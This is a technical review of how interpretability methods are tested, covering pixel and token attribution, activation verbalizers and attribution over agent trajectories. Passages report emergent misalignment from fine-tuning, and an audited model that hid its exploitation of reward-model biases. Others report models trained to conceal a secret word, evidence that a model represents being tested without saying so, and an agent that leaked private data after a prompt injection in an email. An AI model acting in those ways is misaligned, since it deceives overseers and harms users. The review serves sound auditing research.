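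With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 0.5%, and a retrained one had an accuracy of 63.53%. A network trained and tested on intact images reached 76.68%. Most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar input.

Hooker and colleagues then compared the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation with a random ranking and with an edge detector. On all three image collections, and at every level of removal from 10% to 90%, the three methods did worse than the random ranking. They did no better than the edge detector. Squaring the scores before ranking made the methods slightly better than random, and averaging the squared scores over noisy copies of the image made them much better.

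This result does not settle how well the three methods work, because the scores describe the original network, not the retrained one. If the same information appears in many pixels, the retrained network can learn to use whichever ones remain. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that it can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects retrained accuracy. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after they removed half the pixels at random but 28% after they removed one random rectangle of the same area, though neither choice used the model. Blurring an attribution map also improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model.

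They also give an example of how this can happen. An input consists of two random bits, and the label equals the first. Some models use the first bit and others use the second, and a faithful attribution marks whichever bit the model uses. When it marks the second bit and ROAR removes it, a retrained model can still read the label from the first. An explanation that always marks the first bit gets a better ROAR result, because removing that bit always removes the information needed to predict the label, but the explanation doesn't show which bit the model used.

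Gradient maps are speckled, so this preference for solid regions may explain much of their poor results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy on small photographs did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation were gone. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to match those of the best methods. Song and colleagues tested only images. For text, the corresponding control would compare scattered random tokens with a random run of adjacent ones. Retraining a large language model for every ranking would also be very expensive.

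### Fluent replacements

An experimenter can replace the removed tokens with sensible text instead of retraining the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model to do this. They masked the top-ranked 10% of a text's tokens, and the second model filled the gaps to suit a different label, such as "negative" instead of "positive". If the classifier's answer did not change, they masked another 10%, up to 50% in total. A better ranking should change the answer with less masking.

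On film-review sentences, with one of the three editors, the fine-tuned classifier required an average of 33.5% masking with the gradient norm, 35.5% with occlusion and 40.5% with gradient × input, compared with 44.6% with a random order. KernelSHAP (44.1%) and Integrated Gradients (45.7%) were close to random. For the instruction-tuned model, the methods ranged only from 40.8% to 44.7%, and a random order required 44.8%. On news articles, no method consistently beat random order for that model.

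The result for Integrated Gradients may be unreliable because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated its integral with five points, while Sundararajan and colleagues had found that 20 to 300 are usually enough. The test also compares each method only with random order. An editor can probably reverse a review's sentiment by replacing its adjectives, so a list of emotional words might do well without any information about the classifier.

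A related test removes part of each token's embedding. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, set each entry of the embedding to zero with a probability that depends on the token's score, then measured how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens changed. On six language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, many standard methods scored at or below the random baseline in some settings. Their own method did better overall, but it measures something close to what the test measures, namely the change in the model's prediction when tokens are replaced with plausible alternatives. The test measures changes across all possible next tokens, so it cannot show whether a method explains the prediction of one particular token.

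### Why one token and not another

Many prompt tokens raise the probability of several answers at once. In "The key to the cabinets", the word "to" may help the model recognise the construction without favouring either verb. Contrastive attribution, which explains the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", removes this common support. With invented scores for each verb, the subtraction looks like this:

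| | The | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "are" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Score for "is" | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

The contrast shows that "cabinets" favoured the wrong verb and "key" the right one. The word "to", which had the second-highest score for "are", no longer has a high score. But "cabinets" and "key" are also the rarest words in the prompt, so the scores still need to be compared with word rarity.

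Subtraction removes only what contributes equally to both answers. With gradient × input, the contrastive score is

$$(g_{\text{are}}-g_{\text{is}})\cdot e$$

where $g$ is the gradient of each logit and $e$ is the token's embedding. The embedding still multiplies the result, so its length can inflate a token's score just as it can when the user explains a single answer.

Rescaling can also prevent cancellation. For Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh divided each answer's scores by their Euclidean norm before subtracting. Suppose two tokens score (3, 4) for one answer and (0, 4) for the other. Plain subtraction gives (3, 0), so the second token correctly drops out. After rescaling, the scores are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the difference is (0.6, −0.2), so the second token appears to oppose the first answer. This may be another reason why these two methods did so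 poorly in their test.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the contrast to mistakes on four benchmarks, covering instructions, mathematics, programming and long agent tasks. They looked for the first wrong token in each response and an alternative that would put the model back on a correct path. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. Only about 200 of 926 failures met these conditions, with rates from 17% to 41% across the benchmarks. The results therefore cover only mistakes that can be traced to a single token, which excludes many reasoning errors.

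The researchers computed the scores with AttnLRP and inspected the maps by hand. In one case, the user had forbidden commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one. In that model's map, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing the comma, but in Qwen3-4B's map it clearly did. On three of the benchmarks, they found an apparent cause in most of the token maps. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained even after they traced the scores through the network's layers.

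A person looking for a cause may find a plausible one even in a wrong attribution map, so the interventions are more informative than reading the map. Masking about two of the top-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to make the model stop preferring the wrong token. To judge how strong this result is, we would need to know how many random tokens, or tokens as rare as the top-scoring ones, must be masked to get the same effect.

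Tan and colleagues also explained the same pairs of tokens in larger models. Where the larger model corrected the mistake, the total scores of the instruction, the question and the partial answer all became negative, favouring the right token. Where the mistake remained, the scores were nearly the same across models. Since the prompt did not change, this is evidence that the scores do not purely reconstruct it. However, relevance scores are meant to add up roughly to the logit difference, so their total should become negative whenever the model switches to preferring the right token, which makes the scores of individual words better evidence.

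### Removal results from 2026

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* introduces a method that starts with the chosen token's output vector and passes it back through the network while holding the activations fixed. It then takes the dot product with each prompt token's embedding. The paper tests this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with factual statements (Known 1000), questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb). It replaces the embeddings of the removed tokens with zeros, and measures the area under the curve of the correct token's probability as the number of selected tokens grows. The figures below are the area for the retention test minus the area for the removal test, so higher is better:

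| | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The new method did best on all three datasets, and Integrated Gradients did far better than random on SQuAD. Average attention came within three points of the new method on SQuAD, even though attention weights are the same for every possible next token. Average attention can do well because the sentence that contains the answer attracts attention and also matters to the answer. A good result on this test therefore does not show that a method can explain why the model preferred one token to another.

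The paper acknowledges that zeroed embeddings may be unlike anything in the training data. As a check, it compares the method's scores for 1,024 attention heads with the measured effects of replacing each head's activations, and finds a correlation of 0.80. This supports the method's scores for internal components but does not test the ranking of prompt tokens.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid holes in the attribution itself. Their score for the token at position $i$ compares the probability of the response given the real prompt with its average over possible replacements:

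$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid x)}{\sum_t b_t\,P(r\mid x_{i\to t})}$$

Here $x_{i\to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ at position $i$, and $b_t$ is the probability that the model gives to $t$ at that position, considering the rest of the prompt. One term in the sum belongs to the original token. If its probability is $b$, the denominator is at least $b\,P(r\mid x)$, and therefore

$$A_i\le-\log b$$

The right-hand side is the token's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected it is given the rest of the prompt. A token with a probability of 0.9 can score at most 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.01 can score up to 4.6. This limit is reasonable because a word the rest of the prompt already implies adds little information, but it leaves more room for high scores on surprising words. Shilpika and colleagues found that scores near zero mostly belonged to predictable tokens, which the formula partly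 explains.

They computed the scores for seven prompts on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. On six of the models, they used removal, retention and two related measures to compare their method with five others, including gradient × input and occlusion. They report that their method did better than the others, or nearly as well, in most cases. They did not compare it with a ranking by surprisal, which would be the obvious control.

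A user can check an attribution by replacing a token instead of removing it. In one of the researchers' examples, Llama-3.2-1B gave a rambling answer to a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe. The second half of the label "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score, and the model preferred a replacement that resembled the end of "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered more coherently, beginning "The answer is 1997".

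### Separating attribution from surprise

*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) controls for surprisal, although it scores tokens in fine-tuning data rather than in a prompt. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Masud and Parvez used 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers, and looked for the words in those answers that were responsible for the misalignment.

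Their score for each answer token $y_i$ is the increase in its log-probability after fine-tuning:

$$s_i=\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_i)-\log p_{\text{base}}(y_i)$$

A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so $s_i$ is at most $-\log p_{\text{base}}(y_i)$, the token's surprisal under the base model. Unexpected tokens can therefore again score higher than expected ones. In Llama, the correlation between score and surprisal was 0.68.

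High scores were common among words that express confidence or play down a risk, such as "completely", "safe" and "unnecessary". In Llama, these words made up 5.3% of all tokens but received 12.9% of the score that belonged to the top-scoring 1%. To check whether surprisal alone explained this, Masud and Parvez sorted all tokens into five groups by surprisal. Within each group, they divided the share of such words among the top-scoring 1% of tokens by their share in the whole group. A ratio of 1 means no preference:

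| | Least surprising | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Most surprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The pattern mostly survives the control in Llama but largely disappears in Qwen, although Qwen's overall preference for these words had looked slightly stronger (2.6 times their share of the data, against 2.4 for Llama). Without the control, the two models would have seemed to support the same conclusion.

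Masud and Parvez then tested the scores by training new, smaller models. They excluded the top-scoring 40% of answer tokens from the training loss but kept them in the text, so the models read these tokens without learning to produce them. This avoids the gaps that deleting tokens would leave. The share of harmful responses to unrelated questions fell from 8.6% to 0.4% in Llama and from 4.5% to 0.1% in Qwen. When a random 40% was excluded instead, the share was 8.0% in Llama and 6.4% in Qwen.

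The top-scoring tokens therefore carry much of the training signal that causes the misalignment. However, the randomly selected tokens matched them only in number. The top-scoring tokens were also more surprising, so excluding them removed more of the loss, and the resulting Llama model was worse at predicting the bad answers overall. Excluding the most surprising 40% of tokens might have reduced the misalignment just as much. Masud and Parvez leave that comparison to future work. They also trained only one model per condition.

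It is still unclear how much information prompt attribution scores add beyond surprisal. An experimenter could group the prompt tokens by surprisal and, within each group, replace high-scoring tokens in one copy of the prompt and low-scoring tokens in another, using fluent text in both. If replacing the high-scoring tokens still has the larger effect, the scores contain information that surprisal does not. Measuring the effect on the difference between two answers would also show whether that information concerns the model's choice between them.

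## Comparing descriptions of activations with what the prompt alone reveals

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every token. An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into words, as a free description or as the answer to a question. It isn't an attribution method, because it doesn't score parts of the prompt, but it can fail in the same way, since an activation depends on the text as well as on the model. A verbalizer may recover the content of the prompt and answer from that alone, which researchers call text inversion. Its answer can then sound like an account of the model's reasoning while containing nothing that a reader couldn't have worked out from the prompt.

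### How verbalizers turn vectors into words

In Patchscopes, the user writes a short prompt for the verbalizer, such as "The name of the city is", inserts an activation from the target model (the model under study), and lets the verbalizer complete the sentence. This needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all the tokens in the target model's prompt at one layer, and fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

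Activation oracles, described by Anthropic, extend this training to more tasks. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one, software adds an activation to the oracle's own vector. The oracle learns to answer questions about the target model's instructions, answer yes/no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after the activation. The prediction task makes up most of the training, and developers can produce unlimited examples because it needs no human labels. This task also directly rewards the oracle for recovering nearby text.

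Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consist of two models. A verbalizer writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector $\hat h(z)$. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

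This formula doesn't require the description to explain what the model does with the activation, and a description that copied the prompt could do very well. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced $h$, so if the description were the original text, the reconstructor could compute nearly the same activation from it. The verbalizer also first learns to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text so far.

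Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the finished descriptions sometimes quote the prompt word for word, but quotation does not dominate. They point out that a description cannot copy a whole training text, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. A summary or a copy of the last few sentences would still fit.

### Answering from the prompt

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested Patchscopes and LIT on a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. It covers six kinds of fact. For example, the target model reads a prompt that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. As an input-only baseline, they gave the same language model the text of the prompt and the question, without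 any activations. These are the average accuracies:

| | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text of the prompt only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it had many attempts at each question. The experimenters inserted the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the result as correct if any output contained the answer. On Llama 3, LIT beat the baseline at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and position (0.66 against 0.59), but did worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

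A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the prompt. But the comparison does not show where LIT's answers came from. The target model and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, so the baseline had access to the same facts about currencies and could compute the same activations by reading the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in five tests of whether their descriptions become more informative during training. A language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five, so they use them only to compare autoencoders with one another.

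### Answering from a reconstructed prompt

A verbalizer does not receive the prompt, so text inversion is possible only if the activations preserve enough of the text. Li and colleagues checked this by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama 3's activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed prompt and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which received no activations.

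When the reconstruction used the activations of all tokens, the answers averaged 0.64 accuracy, the same as LIT and the baseline with the real prompt. When it used a single activation, the best version averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes benefited from many layers, and averaged only about 0.1 with one source layer and one target layer.

This rules out the defence that a verbalizer can't recover the text because activations scramble it too much. LIT could therefore have reached its overall score by text inversion, although this doesn't show that it did. LIT still scored higher on the two questions about athletes. It may have extracted more information from the activations, or its answers may just have been shorter. Only the first 20 tokens of each answer counted, which put the wordier ordinary model at a disadvantage.

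*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion the goal. The method reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation of its last token, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. On Llama 3.1, it scored 0.61 on questions about the text's gist and details, compared with 0.49 for the best verbalizer that answers questions directly. The model that scored the answers also supplied the training signal, which may have raised the method's score. Text inversion is the right approach to these questions because they are about what the text said. It cannot answer a question about what the target model inferred from the text unless the model that reads the reconstruction happens to infer the same thing.

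### Giving the two models different knowledge

For their third experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of and interviews with invented people, and left the verbalizer without this training. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. In the first version, these attributes fitted the person's name, so that someone who knew only the name could guess some of them. In the second version, the experimenters shuffled the attributes between people. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes:

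| | Attributes that fit the names | Shuffled attributes | Made-up attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Text of the prompt only | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In the first version, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when the name was no longer a clue. When the verbalizer received activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones that model had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names rather than reading the target model's knowledge. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, probably because there are few plausible answers and it gets many guesses.

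The experimenters also did the reverse and trained the verbalizer on facts about made-up people. LIT then averaged 0.24 accuracy when the target model had learned those facts too, and 0.27 when the target was an ordinary Llama 3 that had never seen them. If the answers had come from the target's knowledge, accuracy with the ordinary Llama 3 should have been zero.

Given these results, a correct answer doesn't prove that the target model knows something if the verbalizer could know or guess it too. The results are less conclusive about whether a verbalizer can ever read knowledge it lacks. A simple classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the target's activations also averaged only about 0.25, with up to ten possible answers per attribute, so the activations given to the verbalizers may have barely contained the facts.

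A verbalizer's own abilities can also mislead more subtly, by adding inferences the model has not made. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An activation oracle might recover those details and make the inference itself.

### Text inversion in activation oracles

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested released oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks designed so that nearby text would not help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

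One task used pairs of puzzles. In one pair, the first puzzle gives a swimming pool's dimensions, 25 metres by 10 metres, while the second omits them and gives only the floor area, 250 square metres. The target model's reasoning about both puzzles sometimes contains the same neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received only the activations for that phrase and had to determine whether information was missing and, if so, what. It classified both versions of the puzzle the same way in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

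The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to change course. To find out how, the experimenters edited the earlier reasoning without changing the words under study. In one case, the model had used an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, and the experimenters replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer correctly changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the words whose activations it had received. Most of the correct answers in this experiment repeated a nearby keyword.

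Jakkli and colleagues also found a case that text inversion does not easily explain. They steered the target model towards talking like a pirate by adding a vector to its activations, and the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text. They recommend that every evaluation include tasks that control for text inversion and a run in which the oracle gets no activations. The run without activations matters because an oracle may answer from what it learned in its own training, as theirs did on topics that Chinese models censor.

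Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, try to remove the incentive for text inversion during training. They have another language model split a chain of thought written by the target model into two parts and write a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part. Replacing LIT's question set with these questions raised the average score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Further changes, such as supplying activations from several layers, raised it to 0.44.

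One AObench test, "Not Just Reading Tokens", is built like the swimming-pool task. The oracle receives activations for identical words that followed different earlier text, and its answers should differ. A failure shows that the oracle recovered little beyond the nearest words. A pass is harder to interpret because the activations also contain traces of the earlier text, so the oracle could pass by recovering that text rather than by describing the model's computation.

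Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of the negative results. On a test of whether a model had adapted its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83. It nearly always answered "No", but it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. This bias toward "No" cannot fully explain the earlier negative result, because that test also found a low AUROC of 0.60, though on only 20 examples.

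They also trained a model on the same tasks with the full text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They do not regard this single run as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but it would have no advantage over reading the text for monitoring a model.

### Tests of natural language autoencoders

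Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their descriptions with several experiments that go beyond recovering the prompt. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, although the word had not appeared in the text. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

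A person who read a line about a carrot and "grab it" might also guess "rabbit", so the description alone proves little. The intervention adds evidence that such descriptions correspond to vectors that affect the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to concluding more than this from such experiments. The vector is built from the edited description, so adding it may work like adding a new instruction to the prompt, whether or not the original description was right about what the activation did.

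In other tests, the descriptions suggested that Claude often represented a situation as a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts produced a description indicating a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was lower for ordinary use and usually fell when the experimenters made the prompts more realistic. But the text also differs in both comparisons, which could explain the lower rates. Of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

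The result of a third comparison is harder to explain by the text alone. The experimenters kept the prompts the same and added a vector to the activations, derived from the difference between a prompt that announces a test and one that does not. Adding the vector made descriptions that mention a test more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. The verbalizer therefore responds to something in the activations that the prompt did not put there. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it could represent that the prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark. None of the three comparisons shows that this state is a belief about being tested.

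The autoencoders also helped in an audit of a model with a hidden objective. The model's training data had included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The model had learned to exploit those biases and hide that it did so. When the auditors asked it general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?", the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. The prompt did not mention the study, so text inversion cannot explain this. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the study too, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this implicit knowledge. To test whether the descriptions drew on the activations or on the verbalizer's own knowledge, one could run the same verbalizer on activations from a model that had never seen the documents.

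A good reconstruction does not show that the details of a description are right. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and changed 1,517 claims in its descriptions, one at a time, to false alternatives. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. It stayed good when the descriptions were paraphrased but became much worse when their content words were masked, so it depends mainly on the gist of the text. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise users to look for recurring themes in the descriptions and not to rely on individual claims.

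### The same text with different weights

An experimenter can rule out text inversion by keeping the whole text the same and changing the target model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using four language models and three copies of each, fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. They used the verbalizers released for the original models, without training them on the copies.

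Four prompts asked for the secret word and contained none of the three words. The table shows how often the descriptions of activations from this shared text named the copy's own word or a word that belonged to another copy:

| | Own secret word | Another copy's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

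At one token of one prompt, the description for the moon copy of Gemma-3-12B mentioned the "name of the celestial body", the ship copy's mentioned word associations for "ship", and the snow copy's mentioned vocabulary about snow, ice and weather.

If these descriptions depended only on the text, so that $E(x,M,o)\approx g(x)$, they would have been the same for all three copies. The verbalizer's own knowledge cannot explain the difference, since the same verbalizer described all three. This control has an advantage over a comparison with a random network because each copy still works as a language model and the experimenters know which word the description should contain. It is close to Li and colleagues' suggestion to find inputs where two models respond differently and check whether their activations lead the verbalizer to give correspondingly different answers.

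The control shows that information from the weights reached the descriptions. It does not show that the model was using the secret word at the point described. Fine-tuning on a single word may leave a trace of it everywhere, and a follow-up study suggests that it does. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a fine-tuned copy and the original model on the same neutral text and gave the verbalizer the difference between their activations:

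$$\Delta_p(x)=h_p^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_p^{\text{original}}(x)$$

Here $p$ is the position in the text $x$. Subtraction removes whatever the text contributes equally to both models. They used 20 secret words per model and recovered most of them. The best positions came before the user's prompt, where the activations cannot depend on what the user asks. A description can therefore reveal what fine-tuning put into a model without explaining how the model arrived at a particular answer.

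Researchers also still need to compare several copies for each word, because the descriptions often mentioned "book", and less often "song", for every copy, including those with a different secret. A verbalizer tested only on the copy hiding "book" would have seemed very successful.

Single words are also easier to recognise than broad changes in behaviour. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the method to three models that had become misaligned after training on harmful advice. An automated auditor was scored from 1 to 5 on how well it identified what the training had changed. It averaged 2.67 with the autoencoder's descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 1.80 with only the models' answers. The autoencoder's descriptions typically began with a text's genre and format, and mentioned the subject of the harmful training only in passing.

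Even in the secret-word experiment, at least three-quarters of the descriptions of the shared text did not name the word. Torrielli and colleagues show that descriptions unrelated to the auditor's question mostly quote and interpret the surrounding text. A single description can combine real information from the weights with a paraphrase of the prompt, and the control supports only the part that changes between models. Testing descriptions of reasoning in the same way would require two models that read the same text and give the same answer for different, known reasons.

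## Explanations of agents' decisions

An agent takes many actions in a row, and each one can change what it reads next. Before a customer-service agent built on a language model issues a refund, it may have read the customer's message, looked up the order, retrieved a memory of past cases and written notes to itself. To explain the refund, an attribution method has to score the parts of this record, called the agent's trajectory. Unlike a classifier given a photograph, the agent writes part of its own input, so an early event may affect the action only through something the agent wrote later.

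### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that learn to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The claims came from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 equated a highlighted region with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three were accompanied by an experiment.

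Atrey and colleagues tested such claims by changing the game's state and having the game redraw the screen. The agent therefore saw a picture the game could have produced, unlike the damaged inputs in many removal tests.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the maps did highlight the tunnel. If this were generally true, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Instead, the highlight became weaker when the experimenters shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. The agent may have learned to aim only at tunnels in the usual place. In that case, people drew a false general conclusion from a correct map.

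In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The experimenters altered the display in four ways, for example by resetting the score to zero every few steps. The agent then earned less reward, by amounts that depended on the alteration, but the pattern of salience on the score changed little. The drop suggests that the agent did use the score, so the maps were right to highlight it. But they did not show what the agent used the score for, or that the altered score was making it play worse.

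Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about agents but not for confirming them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically inspect the maps by eye, looking at a few game states from a single agent.

While these experiments changed the game and kept the network, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) changed the network in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained agents on four games, randomized each network's weights from the output layer down, and compared the maps for 1,000 states per game. Most of the five methods depended on the weights about as much as the best methods for image classifiers. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues,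 2017). Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized.

Noise Sensitivity blurs a small circle of the screen and adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all the actions:

$$S=\tfrac12\sum_a (q_a-q'_a)^2$$

Here $q_a$ is the network's output for action $a$ before blurring, and $q'_a$ is the output after. If blurring one spot changes the outputs for "left" and "right" by (3, 0), and blurring another changes them by (0, 3), both spots score 4.5, whichever action the agent chose.

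The formula also suggests why the output layer matters so little. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that the blurring causes in the last hidden layer. If the output weights for $m$ actions are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb E[S]=\tfrac12\,m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

With a random output layer, the map shows how strongly each spot disturbs the hidden layer. A trained output layer gives a similar map unless its weights favour particular directions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended far more on the learned weights.

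They also found a harmless kind of copying in LIME, another of the methods. LIME divides the screen into regions before it queries the network and gives every pixel in a region the same score. The borders between regions therefore stay in place whatever the weights are, so the similarity of edge directions (HOG) stayed high while the other two measures fell.

Which output to explain is also less obvious for these agents than for a classifier, because each output combines the value of the current situation with the advantage of one action over the others. All but one of the methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good indicator of how well the game is going but may be irrelevant to the best next move. A map of the chosen action's output can therefore mostly explain why the situation is good.

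### Scoring a trajectory one component at a time

For an agent built on a language model, the trajectory is text. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide it into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, each of which is one observation, such as a tool result, or one thing the agent wrote or did. They then reveal the trajectory to the model one component at a time. At each point they compute the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took, and record the gain:

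$$\psi_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\ldots,C_i),\qquad g_i=\psi_i-\psi_{i-1}$$

A component with a large gain made the action much more likely when it arrived.

The second stage looks inside the high-scoring components. Let $P$ be the trajectory up to the end of such a component, and $s$ one of its sentences. The method computes how much the log-probability falls without the sentence, and how close the sentence alone comes to the full text:

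$$\text{Drop}(s)=\log p(a\mid P)-\log p(a\mid P\setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid P)$$

The sentence's score is the sum of the two. The term for the full text cancels, which leaves

$$\text{Drop}(s)+\text{Hold}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid P\setminus s)$$

The score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything else. The first term probably favours sentences that share words with the action, since a sentence that names a café makes an answer naming that café more likely even without any other context.

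Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both to run the agent and to compute the scores. They designed seven of the tasks themselves and took one from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In one of the eight, an email containing a malicious instruction made the agent leak private information. In the other seven, these components scored highest:

| What the agent did | Highest-scoring component | Source |
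|---|---|---|
| Recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | A report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself | User |
| Moved a delivery to the garage in heavy rain | A memory update about the rain | Agent |
| Recommended gentle exercise for an injured knee | An earlier reply about the injury | Agent |
| Wrongly answered "Belarus" | The first web search results | Tool |
| Answered two questions about a memo | The questions | User |
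| Wrote a manual based on a report it had not found | The request, which described the report | User |
| Added up the costs in a file | The contents of the file | Tool |

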